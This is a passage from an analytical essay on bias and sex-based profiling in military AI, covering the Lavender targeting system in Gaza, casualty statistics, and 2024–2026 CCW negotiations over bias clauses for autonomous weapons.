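The inference from facial recognition to weapons has a more basic weakness, because most weapon sensors detect heat, radar reflections or the shape of an object and do not identify faces. NIST complains that journalists confuse detecting a face with recognising one. Chandler describes the Kargu-2, a drone that may have attacked retreating forces in Libya in 2020 without an operator's help. It reportedly selects people by classifying objects, and a promotional video shows it exploding in front of a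 square target. NIST's ratios do not apply to such a weapon. It could be biased in other ways, for instance by mistaking a farm tool for a rifle in places where its developers never collected pictures. Only tests of that weapon could show such a bias.

The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, recounts reports that Israel has used face recognition in Gaza. But no army has released error rates by sex, age or ethnicity for any system that helps it choose targets. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, note that there is also no transparency about military data sets or the assumptions in them. Civilian research makes it likely that military systems err more often for some groups than for others, but it does not show how large the differences are or which group they would harm.

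Accuracy does not always benefit the people a system recognises. Chandler points out that the people a military system must represent adequately are also the people it may kill. In the invented district, better data on the minority would help the army spare civilians if it wanted to, but a government that wanted to attack the minority would use the same data to find its members.

Even in civilian use, much of the harm depends on what people do with a match. The Federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, mostly of Black people. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation warns that having a person confirm each match is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its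 errors come in hard cases that people may be unable to correct.

### Lavender

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than one should, and its best-known military example comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army had trained a system called Lavender on data about known militants, and that the system then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of the militants' characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held about 37,000 names. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims, adds that the training data included some civil defence workers, who are civilians.

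According to Abraham, the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90 per cent were correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the target was male. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. The reasoning was that the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so any woman on the list had to be an error.

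Listening for a male voice catches only the errors that involve women. As a hypothetical example, suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are civilians, including 20 women. The check removes the 20 women but leaves all 80 civilian men, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent. The check would miss the mistakes that B. said often arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

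This is narrower than the American counting rule, because on this account software had already marked each man for other reasons, and his sex only confirmed the suspicion. But the effect on civilians was similar, because only women marked by mistake had a safeguard.

Lavender was a decision-support system, and people made the sex check. It is not known whether the software used sex to calculate its scores. If the officers are right, the case is good evidence that soldiers under pressure use maleness as a shortcut, but weak evidence that machines learn to do so. On their account, as in Uruzgan, human control did not prevent profiling. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", which is close to what campaigners mean by digital dehumanisation. A check that takes 20 seconds and requires only a voice would also be easy to automate, and an army could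 write "male" into the target profile and remove the officers with very little loss.

The Israeli military denies the central claim, saying in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The Washington Times (2024) reports the military's position that such systems are "merely tools for analysts", who are ordered to verify independently that each target is lawful. Those orders may well exist, and officers may have ignored them in the first weeks of the war. The denial that any system identifies operatives is harder to reconcile with Abraham's account. The officers he cites are anonymous, but they described the procedure in detail and to their own discredit, and the military has released no records that would refute them.

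Proxies other than sex were also doubtful. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, on how to build a "target machine". Its examples of suspicious features include changing phones every few months and moving frequently. But the war has driven most of Gaza's people from their homes, so frequent moves are a sign of being displaced. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) argues that bias in military systems is often subtler than policy debates suggest, and can involve disability, age, class, language and culture as well as sex and race.

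Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two related systems. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while "Where's Daddy?" uses phone locations to alert the military when a marked person reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch doubts that phone data are accurate enough for this. A phone's location also doesn't show who else is in the house.

Later criticism has focused on the scale of the bombing. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who think the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026),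 an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender violates IHL. If these critics are right, the system would have killed many civilians even if it had not profiled people by sex.

### What the casualty figures can show

In November 2024 the UN human rights office published an analysis of 8,119 deaths in Gaza that it had verified. The dead included 3,588 children and 2,036 women, and the remaining 31 per cent or so were men. Men make up roughly a quarter of Gaza's population, so they were somewhat overrepresented among the dead. As with the drone strikes in Pakistan, that does not establish profiling, since the fighters were men too. Men may also have gone out more often to look for food or dig for survivors. Most of the deaths the office had verified were in residential buildings, where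 families die together, so its figures may understate the share of men.

A high proportion of women and children among the dead does not rule out profiling. Suppose an army selected only men as targets and bombed each one at home, killing him, his wife and their three children. Four out of five of the dead would be women and children.

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May that year. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the dead. The true share of fighters is probably higher, since Israel will also have killed some it never identified. But the database does not separate civilians whom officers mistook for fighters from those who happened to be near a target, and only the first group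 could be victims of profiling.

AI can also contribute to civilian deaths where nobody has alleged profiling. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, and press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

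## Do states treat bias as discrimination or as a matter of legal compliance?

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiaries. At first, several governments described bias as discrimination and wanted the talks' reports to mention race and gender. The drafts that followed did not name any group of people. By September 2026, the main dispute was whether bias matters only when it makes a weapon more likely to hit civilians.

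The two views can lead to different judgments of the same weapon. Suppose a weapon makes few mistakes overall but wrongly attacks one ethnic group five times as often as another. Someone who sees bias as discrimination will object to it, while someone who sees bias as a matter of compliance with IHL will ask only whether it meets the ordinary rules on attacks.

### How the talks work

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on these weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of national delegations, took over in 2017. Campaigners, universities and the ICRC can speak but cannot take part in decisions.

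From 2024 to 2026 the group had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in successive drafts known as the rolling text. Delegates argued at length over whether to use "must", which means a legal duty, or "should", which means a recommendation. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules and say existing law is enough.

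### How the groups dropped out of the text

Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay raised bias in a joint paper in 2021. A 2023 draft of the group's report mentioned "unintended bias" in passing, and the Philippines asked for a clearer statement of the risks of racial and gender bias. Canada wanted the report to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported both countries, and Mexico asked for measures to prevent bias rather than mitigate it. The final report, also from 2023, listed measures to reduce "unintended bias" in AI and automation bias in the people who operate it, but included none of these proposals.

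In March 2024 some of the same states tried again with a working paper called "Addressing bias in autonomous weapons". *Bias in Military AI* (2024), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine sponsors of the paper, including Austria, Canada, Germany, Mexico and Uruguay. The group held the resulting debate under the heading "risk mitigation and confidence building". Bode called it the group's most substantive debate on bias so far, and argued that technical solutions would not be enough because bias is as much a social problem as a technical one.

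The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, asks states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", and names data sets as one place where it can arise. A second clause asks the same for automation bias. The wording includes Mexico's term, "prevent", but also "mitigate". The text does not mention sex, race, age or disability.

Both clauses appear in a list of measures that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". The December draft therefore treated reducing bias as good practice beyond what the law requires, rather than as a matter of discrimination or legal compliance. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots called for the phrase about legal obligations to be removed because it wanted the listed measures to become binding.

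### The September 2026 session

By the group's last session the first clause also mentioned bias in AI models. On 2 September the American delegate said that the two bias paragraphs were "not related to IHL", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. The delegate then proposed a link to IHL, under which states should mitigate unintended bias that "may increase the risk" of a weapon engaging civilians or civilian objects. The next day the United States said that the purpose of such measures was to ensure compliance with IHL. Its complaint was apparently that the draft omitted this purpose.

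Ukraine also tied bias to IHL, but to argue for a stronger clause. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the group on the afternoon of 2 September that it saw bias mitigation as part of the precautions an attacker has to take. Because precautions are a duty, Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should". Neither its version nor the American one makes unequal treatment itself the problem. The American version would cover only bias that endangers civilians and would leave the measures voluntary, while Ukraine's would make them compulsory.

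Most of the other states that commented wanted to keep the paragraphs. India and Türkiye supported them as drafted, and Türkiye added that they should not discourage AI models that can withstand jamming. Chile read the clause as requiring due diligence rather than guaranteeing that a system would be free of bias. Norway came closest to defending the broader view. It was willing to mention the risk to civilians as an example, but did not think reducing that risk was "the only purpose" of mitigating bias, though it did not name any others.

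No state that commented on the two paragraphs that day named race, gender, age or disability. Stop Killer Robots did, describing the problem as one of sexism, racism and ableism. The Philippines, which had asked for references to race and gender in 2023, now called the June 2026 version of the text "balanced and well-structured". Canada proposed changes to five paragraphs, none of them about bias. One change would remove a reference to "ethical considerations" because, Canada argued, IHL does not oblige states to consider ethics. These governments may not have changed their minds, since with three days left, a state that wanted any clause on bias had good reason not to reopen it.

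Ireland made the general case for going beyond existing law, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling". It pointed out that the CCW's protocol on mines contains technical design requirements that general IHL does not. The Philippines saw two camps, one that considered IHL sufficient and one that thought these weapons needed further safeguards. The kind of anti-discrimination clause that states had requested in 2023 would need the support of both camps.

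The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, in which "as feasible" replaced "as much as possible". Peru and Panama had asked for similar wording. But Britain worried that states might read the phrase as limiting which measures they had to try, rather than how far they had to reduce the bias, and Switzerland thought it gave states too much flexibility. The United States suggested dropping the qualifier, and the chair agreed. The American request for a link to IHL remains unresolved in the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, pending informal talks. Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were open to such a link, but Switzerland argued that a clause that says only "should" can also serve purposes beyond compliance.

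The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair of the next meeting in a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair's draft recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Under the consensus rule, any party could still block a stronger clause on bias.

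### How far IHL deals with bias

There is a good case for treating bias as a matter of compliance. Attacking people merely because they are men of fighting age is already unlawful, as Heller's test for signature strikes shows. The December draft repeats that nobody may make civilians the object of an attack by an autonomous weapon. A separate rule against profiling by sex would forbid little that IHL permits, at least where the profile consists only of sex and age.

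IHL also applies to many errors that fall unequally on different groups. SIPRI's 2025 report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which draws on an expert workshop, examines this in detail because, it says, states rarely discuss bias in depth, let alone as a legal matter. On the ICRC's blog, Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of SIPRI summarise the argument that bias may affect compliance with the rules on distinction and proportionality, and especially with the duty to take precautions.

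A system that mistakes farmers for fighters, for example, will direct attacks at civilians. One that overlooks wheelchair users near a target will lead the commander to underestimate civilian harm. A commander who knows that a system often misjudges a group could decide not to use it where that group lives, and the duty to take feasible precautions may require this. If Bruun and Bo are right, Ukraine's "must" has a firm basis in existing law, at least for bias that endangers civilians.

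Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also gives governments a way to find such problems, because it requires parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. As part of the review, testers could compare a system's error rates across groups. If it wrongly selected 1 per cent of civilians in one group and 2 per cent in another, they would need about 2,300 civilians from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A sample that large is practical for men and women, but much harder to get for elderly disabled women from a small minority.

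However, the bias clause applies only to "unintended bias". The clause is limited in this way because any weapon that attacks fighters and spares civilians is meant to treat people differently. But if a government deliberately writes "male" into a target profile, that bias is intended too. The drafts give data sets and AI models as the sources of bias, which suggests engineering accidents rather than decisions about whom to target. The clause could also be read to cover the extra deaths of civilian men, since the government meant to hit fighters and those deaths were unintended. Even then, a state could keep "male" in the profile and only try to reduce the resulting errors.

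That leaves deliberate proxies to the general rules of IHL. These rules are least clear when being male is decisive only in combination with other evidence, such as carrying a long object at night near a road that insurgents use. Because there is no agreed standard of certainty, a government's lawyers could approve such a profile in good faith.

IHL also sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups. In a hypothetical town with 800 majority and 200 minority civilians, system A wrongly selects 2 per cent of each group, or 16 majority and 4 minority civilians. System B wrongly selects 1 per cent of the majority and 5 per cent of the minority, or 8 and 10. If the systems are otherwise alike, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours B, because it makes 18 mistakes instead of 20. But under B, a minority civilian is five times as likely as a majority one to be selected by mistake.

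If the developers could feasibly lower B's error rate for the minority, the duty to take precautions might require them or the commander to act. If they couldn't, IHL would impose no further duty concerning the gap. Someone who regards the gap as discrimination would still want the government to justify it, and might refuse to use B at all. The American proposal gives no clear answer, because the answer depends on what one compares B with. If B erred at the majority's rate for everyone, it would wrongly select 8 fewer minority civilians, so its bias does increase the risk. Compared with A, however, B puts fewer civilians at risk.

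Human rights law prohibits discrimination, though states disagree about how it applies to attacks in war. On 2 September, Israel proposed replacing "international law" with "applicable IHL" in the introduction to the paragraph on weapons reviews. It said the change was for consistency and to avoid a broader legal standard. A review that considered only IHL could leave out the rules that deal most directly with discrimination.

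Even a thorough review depends on knowing who was a fighter. If testers use records from an army that counted unidentified men as combatants, a system that selects such men will look accurate. Outsiders would have trouble discovering this. The December draft encourages states to share how they review weapons, but voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It contains no request for states to publish target profiles or error rates.

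It may also be difficult to find out after an attack whether sex influenced the system's choice. Italy told the group that mitigating unintended bias required explainability, meaning that people can understand how a system reached its output. The chair's draft of 3 September dropped the word but kept "traceable". Britain had explained that traceability normally means being able to reconstruct a system's data and the logic of its decisions. Israel and the United States wanted to delete the whole subparagraph. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had suggested asking states to keep operational logs. These would help a government investigate its own weapons, but would help outsiders only if the government released them.

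The same draft removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting the draft that some delegations could not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Without that paragraph, the draft directly prohibited using a weapon with an unlawful profile, but not building one.

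### What a ban on targeting people would add

The ICRC (2026) proposed a different solution in a working paper for the session. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks. An ordinary car can become a lawful target when fighters use it, but it is not military by nature. This rule would therefore have barred autonomous weapons from attacking the Uruzgan convoy, however their software classified the passengers. The December draft contained a weaker version, saying that states should restrict the weapons to "military objects".

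A ban would cover profiling by sex whether a government chose it or a system learned it from data. Nobody would have to decide how much weight "male" may carry in a target profile, or how large a gap in error rates is acceptable when a machine selects people. Some breaches would also be easier to detect without seeing the weapon's code. If an autonomous weapon killed a man walking alone in a field, with nothing military nearby, investigators would have grounds for suspicion, though they would still have to show that the weapon had acted autonomously and had not missed a different target.

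A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not make the bias clause redundant. A weapon that attacks only tanks can still kill bystanders, and may do so more often if it fails to recognise some of them as people. The ban would also not be simple to verify in advance, since a software update might turn a drone that recognises tanks into one that recognises people.

Political support for a ban on targeting people is also uncertain. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready in August to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, but that text did not include such a ban.

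Neither the ban nor the bias clause would have applied to the practices that prompted the critics' concern. The group's text covers only autonomous weapons, but people chose the targets in the American drone campaigns and approved Lavender's proposals in Gaza. An army could comply with a ban by having an officer approve each name in 20 seconds. SIPRI's report covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, and the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to both.
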